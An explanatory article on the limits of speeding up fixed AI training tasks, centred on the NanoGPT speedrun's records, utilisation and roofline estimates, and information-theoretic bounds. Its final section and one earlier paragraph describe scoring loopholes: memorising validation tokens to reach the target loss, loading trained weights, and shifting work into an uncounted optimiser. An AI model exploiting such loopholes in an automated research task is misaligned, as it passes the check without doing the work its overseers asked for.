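# How fast can a fixed AI training task be made, and why parts of training reach their limits before the whole

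## What does it mean for a training task to have a ceiling?

A fixed training task is a machine-learning problem in which the training method may change but the target result, the rules and usually the hardware stay the same. Researchers use such tasks to measure progress in training methods, by comparing how long different methods take to reach the target on the same hardware. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time on eight H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips). *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the starting code needed about 45 minutes.

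A training task's ceiling is the largest speedup that any permitted method could reach. Every task has one, since no run finishes in zero time, but researchers rarely know how high it is. The word also covers several limits with different causes.

### What a fixed task holds constant

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually followed. It then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next batch.

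Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. Validation loss is the same average on text held out from training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising. The speedrun's target is a validation loss of 3.28, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

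Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard formula for it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset grow. A target loss below E is therefore unreachable at any size. Many combinations of N and D reach a target above E, and a better method lowers the N and D needed to reach it.

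The computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains where the six comes from. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working the error back through it takes about four. A model of 124 million parameters that trains on one billion tokens therefore needs roughly 7 × 10^17 FLOP.

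Tasks differ in how much they fix. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, sets several tasks with similar terms. In one, entrants minimise the FLOP spent per token. They must keep validation loss below 1.05 bits per byte of text, use at most 50.3 million parameters and 44 GiB of memory, and draw on a fixed pool of 631.2 million tokens. In another, they minimise memory, and FLOP per token is among the limits. The scoring rules also matter. The FLOP count leaves out the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the parameters, so an entrant could move work there without worsening the score.

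A ceiling therefore depends on what the rules permit. If entrants could load a finished model, the training time would drop to almost nothing. A less extreme case is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of BERT's training computation, but someone had to train BERT first. A contest that supplied the larger model would have a much higher ceiling than one in which everybody starts from raw text.

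### The time identity

Three quantities determine how long a run takes:

training time = FLOP required / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Peak FLOP per second is the combined rated maximum of all the chips, and utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieves. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with little communication between chips, uses this relation with the rule of thumb above in the numerator. By convention, utilisation counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, so repeated or wasted work does not raise it. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for a training library, defines it this way.

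Epoch AI's guide estimates the compute used to train iGPT-L, one of OpenAI's ImageGPT models. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. By the same identity, 100 of these chips would need 25 days, or 12.5 days if the programmers could double utilisation to 60%.

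On given hardware, a method can shorten training by cutting the FLOP required or by using the chips better. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured only the FLOP required. They looked for the least computation later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as much computation. A design can also reduce the number of passes while increasing the computation in each. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but about 2.6 times more FLOP per pass, which left a gain of 4.3.

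Progress can look much greater when measured in dollars than in FLOP. Hernandez and Brown compare their figures with DawnBench, a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. For the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown had found only a tenfold fall in FLOP. The dollar figure also reflects newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation. Timing a task in minutes on fixed hardware excludes the effects of newer chips and rental prices, but still combines changes in utilisation with changes in FLOP.

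Utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 on H100s. Full utilisation would have made that run 2.3 to 2.6 times faster. Larger gains have to come from using fewer FLOP or from switching to a number format with fewer bits, which raises the same chip's peak speed at some risk to accuracy. Switching formats counts here as using the chips better.

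The terms also interact. Suppose a new design halves the FLOP required but splits the work into pieces that the hardware handles less efficiently, so utilisation falls from 40% to 30%. Halving the FLOP would have doubled the speed at constant utilisation, but the run gets only 1.5 times faster.

### Physical, mathematical and practical ceilings

A physical ceiling is the fastest speed the hardware can reach. For a given number of FLOP, it follows from setting utilisation to 100% in the time identity. The true limit on speed is usually lower than this calculation suggests, because chips also have to fetch numbers from memory, and the arithmetic units stand idle while they wait. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on university budgets, begins by dividing total FLOP by the manufacturer's rated speed, and warns that the result assumes an unrealistic 100% utilisation.

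The mathematical ceiling concerns the numerator. A task is at this ceiling when no permitted algorithm can reach the target with fewer operations. For some classic problems, computer scientists can prove where the ceiling lies. Sorting n items by comparing them in pairs, for example, takes on the order of n log n comparisons, and no algorithm can improve on that order. Nobody has a comparable proof for training a language model. Hernandez and Brown give two reasons: training looks for an approximate solution, whereas sorting has a perfect one, and deep learning lacks a clear measure of problem difficulty. Ho and colleagues likewise write that machine learning is hard to analyze this way. A new record proves that the ceiling is at least that high but gives no upper bound.

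The algorithm with the fewest operations may run inefficiently on the chips, so it would be wrong to calculate the two ceilings separately and multiply them.

The practical ceiling is the point at which further gains cost more than anyone will spend, and it may come long before either of the other two limits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun costs "very roughly" 2,500 dollars in human labour. Halving the time takes about 69 successive cuts of 1%, so at a constant price the next halving would cost some 170,000 dollars. The price would probably rise, because people tend to find the cheap improvements first. Cheaper labour would raise the ceiling, and METR ran the same contest with AI agents to find out when they are more cost-effective than people. Its preliminary answer was that human work becomes more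 cost-effective at budgets somewhere between zero and 3,000 dollars.

People can keep working on faster training in general after a particular task has reached its limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that optimisation for one hardware configuration and model size always has a ceiling, but that the work never ends because the configuration keeps changing. In a fixed task the configuration stays the same, so it provides no new work of this kind.

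### Speedup so far and headroom left

The speedup compares the best current method with a baseline, and headroom is the factor by which that method could still be sped up before reaching the ceiling. Suppose we knew the shortest possible time for each of two invented tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the first program | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Best time now | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
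| Least possible time | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Speedup so far | 30× | 3× |
| Headroom | 2× | 100× |
| Ceiling (speedup × headroom) | 60× | 300× |

Task A's 30-fold speedup does not show whether the task has much room left for progress or is nearly exhausted. A slow baseline inflates the speedup and the ceiling by the same factor, so it does not change the headroom. If Task A's first program had been written more carefully and had taken 6 minutes, the speedup would be 3×, the same as for Task B, and the headroom would still be 2×.

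Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, gives a real example. In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at MIT, Schardl (2023) goes through a series of programs that multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one machine. Plain Python took 21,042 seconds and the best hand-tuned version took 0.39 seconds, a speedup of 53,292. That version ran at 41.7% of the machine's peak, so the same operations could run at most 2.4 times faster. Intel's own library achieved part of that gain, taking about 0.30 seconds on repeated runs. Schardl then started from a fairly good program on a newer machine. The total speedup there was only 21, but the final version ended closer to the limit, at 57.7% of peak, leaving room for at most another factor of 1.7.

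Schardl could compute the headroom because the number of operations was known and fixed. In training, that number is neither known nor fixed, and even the baseline can be a matter of choice. AlexNet's creators trained it for 90 passes through the data, although it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown note that stopping at 62 would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold, with no change in the best modern method.

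### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

Gains in training speed multiply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. If one of each could be combined without interference, the total gain would be 1.2 × 2 × 10 = 24. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. In base ten, the three gains are 0.08, 0.30 and 1.00, which add up to 1.38, the logarithm of 24. The unit on this scale is the order of magnitude (OOM), which is a factor of ten.

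On this scale, a 10% cut counts the same whether it takes six minutes off an hour or twelve seconds off two minutes. Speedup and headroom also add up to the ceiling. Task A has been sped up by 1.48 OOMs and has 0.30 left, while Task B has been sped up by 0.48 and has 2.00 left. Adding them assumes that the gains are independent, but Hernandez and Brown caution that efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

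Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it measures better methods and bigger runs on one scale. A method that reaches the same loss with half the FLOP doubles effective compute. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of its growth, which they called speculative. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on their image task grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million, or about 6.9 orders of magnitude.

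A method may help large models more than small ones, which a single number for efficiency doesn't show. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, illustrates this with a hypothetical innovation that saves a factor of two for a model of 10^5 parameters and a factor of ten for one of 10^15. This matters little within a fixed training task, because the target keeps the scale within a narrow range. It becomes a serious problem when someone measures efficiency on a small task and applies the result to a large one.

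Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on AI systems that improve AI, measures the distance to the limits in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. It notes that progress goes to infinity in simplified growth models. Anyone using such a model, with an assumed rate at which research improves software (the returns to research), therefore has to ask whether the ceiling is far enough away for progress to accelerate over many OOMs, or near enough to slow it almost from the start.

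## How much faster has the NanoGPT speedrun become, and where did the gains come from?

Entrants to the NanoGPT speedrun cut its training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 77 seconds in June 2026, a roughly 35-fold speedup. Most of the gain came from methods that reach the target with less computation, many of which already existed in published research.

### The rules

The speedrun grew out of code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote NanoGPT, a compact program for training language models. In 2024 he used a related program, llm.c, to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019. His run took 45 minutes on eight H100s and reached a validation loss of about 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, used that time as the baseline and that loss as the target.

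*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets three rules. Entrants may not change the stream of training or validation tokens, but they may divide it into batches and sequences differently. The mean validation loss must be 3.28 or lower, and because loss varies by chance, entrants must submit enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. The third rule forbids extra settings for the compiler, the software that translates the program into instructions for the chips. Entrants may change anything else.

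The clock does not run during compilation, which takes about five minutes the first time. Before the third rule, entrants used a setting that added about 25 minutes of compilation to save about 3 seconds of training. Jordan banned it after record 21 and changed how the program warms up before timing starts. After these changes, the same code took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933.

The rule on tokens also excludes a faster method. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, a contributor trained a model in 2.77 minutes by splitting text into tokens differently. This nearly halved the vocabulary, which reduced the work in the layers that read and predict tokens by about as much. Jordan lists the run as notable but does not count it as a record.

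The speedrun has two main tracks. According to METR, the small track starts from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and has the 3.28 target, while the medium track starts from a 350-million-parameter version and has a target of 2.92. In another, narrower track, entrants may change only the optimiser. The times below are all from the small track.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Time | Speedup since May 2024 | Main change in that record |
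|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1× | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8× | Muon optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | 8.9× | FlexAttention |
| January 2025 | 3.14 min | 14× | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 31× | 77th record |
| June 2026 | 77.34 s | 35× | Changes found by an automated system |

Contributors cut the record to under three minutes in January 2025, less than eight months after the baseline. Progress then stalled until July, and a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled thinking that the contest had saturated after a 15-fold improvement. By October 2025 the record was 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR counts 82 records by April 2026, for a total speedup of 33-fold. It finds that ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of that speedup, and no record after the nineteenth added more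 than 8%.

In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described an 81.2-second submission, when the standing record was about 81.8 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) announced that an automated research system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* lists the new time as 77.5 seconds.

Differences this small mean little unless the runs use the same machine. When djdumpling ran an earlier record's code on a rented machine with eight H100s, the run took 85.9 seconds, about four seconds longer than the official time. That gap is several times larger than the improvement in the May submission.

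### Four improvements, step by step

In October 2024, the Muon optimiser cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and refinements a week later brought it to 22.3. Most of a model's parameters are in matrices, and the optimiser's update to each matrix after a batch is also a matrix. That update combines perpendicular directions, each with a size called a singular value. A few directions are often much larger than the rest, so the model learns quickly along those and slowly along the others. Muon keeps the directions but makes their sizes roughly equal.

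Computing the directions exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times. Each application changes a singular value s to:

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The program does this by multiplying matrices, which the chips do fast, without computing the singular values. After five applications, a direction that starts with a size of 1 and one that starts with a size of 0.01 both have a size of about 0.70. The sizes do not settle on exactly 1, but Jordan found that a range of roughly 0.68 to 1.13 was good enough. He estimates that a model learns about 1.5 times as much per token with Muon as with a standard optimiser, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

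**FlexAttention.** Attention lets each token in a language model use information from earlier tokens. The speedrun code used to split text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each token could use only the earlier tokens in its own sequence. The model therefore had little context near the start of each sequence, which made the next token harder to predict.

Longer sequences reduce this problem but require much more computation for attention, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. A batch of 65,536 tokens contains about 34 million pairs when divided into sequences of 1,024, and about 2.1 billion when treated as one sequence. FlexAttention, a tool in the PyTorch programming library, lets the programmer specify which pairs to include and skips blocks of pairs that are not needed. For example, if attention for each token is limited to a window of at most 1,024 tokens,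 the long sequence needs only about 67 million pairs. Switching to sequences of 64K tokens with FlexAttention cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. The next record used a short window at the start of training and a longer one later, which cut the time to 4.66 minutes.

One gain came from using 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, which turns the model's internal vector for each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the vector has 768 entries, so this layer's matrix has about 39 million entries, and multiplying by it is the largest single multiplication in the model. H100s can multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the peak speed of 16-bit numbers. The program scales the numbers to fit the narrow 8-bit range, rounds them, multiplies them and scales the result back.

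According to documentation on Mintlify for nanochat, a later training program by Karpathy, each 8-bit step is slightly worse but much faster, and the net effect is positive. The speedrun record that introduced the 8-bit output layer cut the time from 3.4 to 3.14 minutes. It also changed the scores' offset and the learning-rate schedule, so the number format accounts for only part of the gain.

**Gated exclusive self-attention.** The May 2026 submission is a good example of how small the late improvements are. In attention, a token gathers information from earlier tokens and also from itself. The model then adds the result to a running vector that already holds the token's own information. Exclusive self-attention removes the duplicate by subtracting the part of the attention output y that points along the token's own value vector v, the vector that the token contributes to attention:

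y ← y − tanh(α) × ⟨y, v̂⟩ v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ⟨y, v̂⟩ measures how much of y points in the direction of v. The model learns a separate correction strength, tanh(α), for each of 36 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). All the strengths start at zero, so the new model initially behaves like the old one. An earlier version with the full correction in three layers missed the target, with a mean loss of 3.28155.

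djdumpling and two classmates tested the final version on eight H200s, a related Nvidia chip. The existing code took 80.40 seconds for 1,440 scheduled steps. Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss to 3.28316, above the limit. With the gated correction, the shorter run reached 3.27865 and took 79.85 seconds. The added calculation used up about two thirds of the time saved by dropping the 30 steps, so the net gain was only 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%.

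### Less computation or faster computation?

Jordan's figures suggest that the first 15-fold speedup came mainly from cutting the FLOP required, with little from better use of the chips. Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 the speedrun needed 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer. The model stayed about the same size, so the FLOP required fell by roughly the same factor, leaving a speedup of only about 1.1 times from everything else.

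Hans Gundlach, who studies algorithmic progress, reached the same figure for the whole period from 2024 to 2026. He used AI coding tools to estimate the tokens and FLOP in each record and compared them with the training times. FLOP reductions explained nearly all the speedup, and other changes contributed a factor of about 1.1. One reason is that the 2024 baseline already used the chips well, so there was less to gain from better engineering.

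However, the factor of 1.1 is a net figure that includes some larger engineering gains. Two records in October 2024 made training 1.27 times faster, cutting the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes, without changing what the model had to calculate. One divided Muon's work among the eight chips and the other upgraded PyTorch. If the estimate of 1.1 is right, other changes must have made the chips less efficient but saved more than enough FLOP to compensate.

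Engineering also mattered during the recovery in 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough time savings for 16 changes. It classes ten as machine learning, which saved about 19 seconds in total, and six as engineering, which saved about 9. The largest engineering gain, about 3 seconds, came from FlashAttention 3, a faster attention library. The largest machine-learning gains, about 4 seconds each, came from varying the attention window and the batch size during training.

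### Old ideas and new ones

For its April 2026 analysis, METR used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to help grade each of the 77 records on two scales. The first was the depth of the idea:

- Shallow changes include adjusting a setting or upgrading a library.
- Moderate changes adapt a method in a way that takes expertise, such as increasing the batch size in three phases.
- Deep changes are new ideas or unexpected uses of old ones. Record 62, for example, assigns each pair of neighbouring tokens to a slot in a table and adds the stored vector to the model's calculations at each layer.
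- Breakthroughs are new research contributions that others adopt widely. METR's example is Muon, which developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Shallow and moderate changes together made training roughly 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. The switch to FlexAttention alone made training about 1.4 times faster, nearly as much as all the deep ideas combined, although METR describes it as essentially a migration to an existing library. The library was sophisticated, but its developers had built it outside the contest.

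The second scale classified ideas by origin. Imported ideas, taken directly from a paper or library, gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas a 3.0-fold speedup, and invented ideas a 1.6-fold speedup. In logarithmic terms, imported ideas account for about 55% of the gain and invented ideas for about 14%.

A third of the later records count as inventions, compared with only one of the first 20, Muon. Most of those first 20 added techniques that were already common in research but missing from Karpathy's baseline. A more modern baseline would have removed much of the gain from existing techniques but left the later inventions in place.

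The grades also involve judgement. METR classes Muon as invented, but someone else could reasonably call it adapted, because Jordan traces its central calculation to a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and many of its settings to an earlier speedrun on image classification. Muon's first record alone was a 1.26-fold speedup, so reclassifying it would reduce the speedup credited to inventions from 1.6-fold to about 1.3-fold.

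Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR grades all four as shallow or moderate. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug people had missed for months. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since a random sample of recent human records would look similar.

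### Comparisons with GPT-2's training in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 five years before the contest began, and training methods had already improved in that time. METR cites two estimates of the full gain since GPT-2. Parker Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell 707-fold, while Gundlach estimates that cost fell about 75-fold.

Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the FLOP required fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 over seven years. Dividing their totals by this leaves the gain from doing the same FLOP faster, which is a factor of about 17 to 26 for Whitfill but only 2 or 3 for Gundlach.

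Their starting points may explain much of this gap. Whitfill includes the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and from FlashAttention, which reduces the time attention spends moving data to and from memory. A program with neither runs very inefficiently on a modern chip, so replacing it yields a large speedup. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPU v3s, Google chips that already multiplied in a 16-bit format, so a comparison based on the price of the original run includes less of the gain from 16-bit arithmetic.

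Gundlach starts with an original cost of $43,000 to $50,000 for training the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. He divides by ten for cheaper hardware and by three for fewer FLOP, which gives about $1,400 to $1,700. Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips. The inputs are uncertain, partly because OpenAI did not say how many times it passed through the training data. Gundlach warns that some of them could be off by a factor of four, enough to erase the gain from better chip use or make it much larger.

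Karpathy calculates that the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality has fallen 600-fold (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3s for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat produced a model at least as good in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun.

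Unlike Whitfill's figure, the 600-fold fall includes better and cheaper hardware. Removing the tenfold hardware gain that Gundlach assumes would leave a fall of about 60-fold, close to his own 75-fold figure. Karpathy also uses a different target for nanochat, a score on CORE, which combines 22 tests. Nanochat may use any training data, whereas the speedrun fixes both the data and the loss. Mintlify's documentation lists 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the nanochat run, about 80 times what the speedrun needed in early 2025.

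## Can a minimum training time be calculated from first principles?

The minimum time eight H100s need to perform a known number of operations follows from the chips' specifications. It was about 69 seconds for the method that set the speedrun's three-minute record in January 2025. Nobody can yet calculate the minimum number of operations the task requires, so the 69 seconds applied only to that method, and later entrants could still look for one with a lower minimum.

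### The roofline model

The roofline model takes account of the time a chip needs to fetch numbers from memory as well as the time it needs for arithmetic. For each operation in a program, it gives this limit:

time ≥ the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move to and from its main memory. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) and move about 3.35 trillion bytes each second, a ratio of roughly 295 FLOP per byte. An operation that does less arithmetic than this per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the maximum speed rises until 295 and then stays flat, and this shape gives the roofline model its name.

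Arithmetic limits some operations in the speedrun's language model, and memory traffic limits others. One matrix multiplication, for example, turns a vector of 768 numbers for each token into a vector of 3,072. For 65,536 tokens on one chip, this takes about 309 billion FLOP and moves about 508 million bytes, which is 608 FLOP per byte. The arithmetic takes at least 0.31 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.15 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the arithmetic sets the minimum time for this operation.

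The program then replaces every negative result with zero and squares the rest. This takes very little arithmetic, but reading the 201 million results from memory and writing them back moves 805 million bytes, which takes at least 0.24 milliseconds, about three quarters as long as the multiplication. Programmers can avoid much of this delay by fusing this step with the multiplication, so that the chip squares each number before sending it to memory. Fusing raises utilisation without changing the FLOP count.

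### The minimum time for the three-minute record

Jordan gives 0.73 billion training tokens for the three-minute run. With the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the calculation is:

6 × 124 million × 0.73 billion ≈ 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP

8 × 989 trillion ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second

5.4 × 10^17 ÷ 7.9 × 10^15 ≈ 69 seconds

The run actually took 2.99 minutes, or about 180 seconds, so utilisation was near 38%. At full utilisation, the run would have been 2.6 times faster.

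The figure of 124 million parameters is the size of the original GPT-2, but entrants had since given the output layer its own matrix, added several tables of vectors and removed attention from one of the twelve layers. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic, so the tables hardly affect the total arithmetic. The matrices that multiply every token's vector contain about 121 million parameters, which is close enough to 124 million for this purpose.

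Nvidia advertises a peak 16-bit rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that rate applies only when two of every four weights are zero. The speedrun's matrices don't have this pattern, so the relevant peak is 989 trillion.

The rule of six leaves out the work of comparing pairs of tokens in attention. Each pair takes about 12 × 768 FLOP per layer, counting the forward and backward passes. If every token attends to 1,024 earlier tokens in 11 layers, attention adds 104 million FLOP per token, or 14%. This is a rough estimate because the actual windows varied in size. The 8-bit output layer lowers the minimum time, because it contains nearly a third of the parameters used in multiplications and can run at twice the 16-bit peak.

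| Work counted, with every chip at peak speed | Least time | Possible speedup from 2.99 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of six, all in 16 bits | 69 s | 2.6× |
| With attention, all in 16 bits | 78 s | 2.3× |
| With attention, output layer in 8 bits | 68 s | 2.7× |
| With attention, everything in 8 bits | 39 s | 4.6× |

The two corrections almost cancel, so the simple estimate is reasonable for the program as entrants ran it. The last row is more hypothetical, since a model trained entirely in 8 bits might need extra tokens to reach the target. An April 2025 record in the contest's medium track included a switch back from an 8-bit output layer.

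Even a program that ran every multiplication at peak speed would take longer than these times, because the eight chips also have to exchange results after each batch. Three records in May 2025 came only from changing how the chips make this exchange, and together they cut the time from 3.014 to 2.966 minutes, or about 3 seconds.

Compilation time can also cancel out an expected speedup. djdumpling tried training on short sequences first and longer ones later, which should have saved about 3 seconds of attention work. Each step ran faster, but every change of length made the software recompile the program, which took more time than the shorter sequences saved.

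Wang reported that the record had fallen to 77.34 seconds by June 2026. The chips would have needed about that long to run the January 2025 method with no idle time. No program keeps chips fully busy, so later entrants must have reduced the work or moved more of it to 8-bit precision.

A full calculation for the 2026 record would need its token count. Jordan's page still listed 0.73 billion tokens after the time had dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds, so that figure may be out of date. The record time does limit how many tokens the run could have processed. In 77.34 seconds, eight H100s can perform at most 6.1 × 10^17 16-bit operations, enough to train a 124-million-parameter model on 0.82 billion tokens. If utilisation had stayed at 38%, the run would have had time for only 0.31 billion tokens, and at 50% for 0.41 billion. Because these utilisation figures are guesses, the estimates cannot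 show how much hardware headroom remains.

### What a better method can change

Entrants can reduce the operations per token by making the model smaller. Jordan lists two records from September 2025 in which entrants removed the first feed-forward layer (a pair of matrices that process each token separately) and then the first attention layer. Below some size, a model learns so much less from each token that the extra tokens it needs cancel the reduction.

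A failed experiment by djdumpling came close to that point. Halving the width of the feed-forward layers saved about 13 seconds but left the loss 0.04 above the target. In the same project, cutting 30 steps had raised the loss by 0.00375, or 0.000125 per step. At that rate, the smaller model would need 320 extra steps to recover 0.04. At about 46 milliseconds each, they would add about 15 seconds, slightly more than the time saved. The model would probably need even more steps, since extra steps tend to help less and less.

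Lowering precision from 16 bits can at most double the H100's peak speed, because the chip's fastest floating-point format is 8-bit. Nobody has found a comparable limit for the number of tokens.

Training also has a sequential part. The program cannot start a step until it has finished the previous one, because each update changes the parameters that the next step uses. Larger batches give a more reliable update and so reduce the number of steps, but with diminishing returns. A common approximation for this trade-off is:

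(S/S_min − 1) × (T/T_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and T is the number of tokens. S_min is the number of steps a run would need with enormous batches, and T_min is the number of tokens it would need with tiny ones. At the batch size where a run needs 2 × S_min steps, it also needs 2 × T_min tokens. At a tenth of that batch size, it needs 1.1 × T_min tokens but 11 × S_min steps.

On eight chips, small batches save time as long as the chips stay busy. The next record after the three-minute run, which mainly came from reducing the batch size, cut the time from 2.992 to 2.933 minutes. In September 2025, entrants cut the record from 2.476 to 2.447 minutes by combining a smaller batch with updating some parameters only every other step.

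Under the roofline model, this cannot continue indefinitely, because the chip has to fetch the whole matrix however few tokens it processes. With 128 tokens per chip, the multiplication in the earlier example does only 106 FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth would limit it to 36% of peak.

Each step also takes some fixed time, such as the delay in starting each operation. djdumpling's run of May 2026 took 81.2 seconds for 1,450 steps, or 56 milliseconds per step. If 2 milliseconds of that were unavoidable, the same number of steps could never take less than 2.9 seconds, however little arithmetic they contained. At present, arithmetic and memory traffic matter far more than this sequential limit.

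The minimum number of steps is as uncertain as the minimum number of tokens, since S_min and T_min are measured for one method and a better optimiser can lower both. In the optimiser-only track, entrants compete on steps instead of seconds. The company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on this track and had to tell them to keep improving after they beat the first goal of 3,500 steps. People later beat the agents' record, and the company started another run to lower it further.

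Methods that would help in longer runs can also be useless in short ones. djdumpling tried several optimisers whose slow-moving averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps, far more than the whole run.

### Counting bits

Information theory seems to offer a floor on the number of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each training token can supply at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits of information. If a model must learn K bits from the text to reach the target loss, the number of training tokens T has to satisfy:

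T ≥ K ÷ 15.6

K is hard to determine. A finished model with 124 million parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 2 billion bits. Using that as K would give a floor of 127 million tokens, about a sixth of what the speedrun needed in early 2025. But many of those bits may be unnecessary. If the model worked as well with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, the supposed floor would drop to 32 million tokens, and a more compact design could lower it again.

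Any working model therefore shows only that K is no larger than the model's size. Calculating a minimum training time requires a lower bound on K, which means proving that no smaller description of the language would predict the text well enough. Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, so such a proof would have to rely on some special property of the text. Nobody has found a property that gives a useful value of K.

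The formula also assumes that all K bits come from the training text, but a programmer can put some of them into the code. How many depends on the rules.

### How the rules set the ceiling

None of Jordan's three numbered rules covers a program that already contains the trained weights and so needs no training. He writes that beyond those rules, "anything and everything is fair game". But the contest's stated task is to train a neural network, and loading a finished one would defeat its purpose.

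The scoring formula allows an even simpler trick. A submission must assign a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. A program could store 7.3 million of those tokens in about 14 megabytes, predict them with certainty, and treat every token in the vocabulary as equally likely for the rest. Its average loss would be 3.28, although it had learned nothing about language.

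This also limits what counting bits can prove about a contest scored on one fixed text. The stored tokens contain about 114 million bits, so K is at most that large, and the floor is at most 7.3 million training tokens. Eight H100s at peak speed would process that many tokens in 0.7 seconds. Scoring each submission on fresh text would remove the trick, but K would then be unknown again.

Legitimate entries also use information from earlier runs, though much less of it. Contributors tuned the learning-rate schedule and other settings by running the program many times, and the recorded time does not include those runs. djdumpling found that new schedules did no better than the existing one, partly because nobody had tuned them as much.

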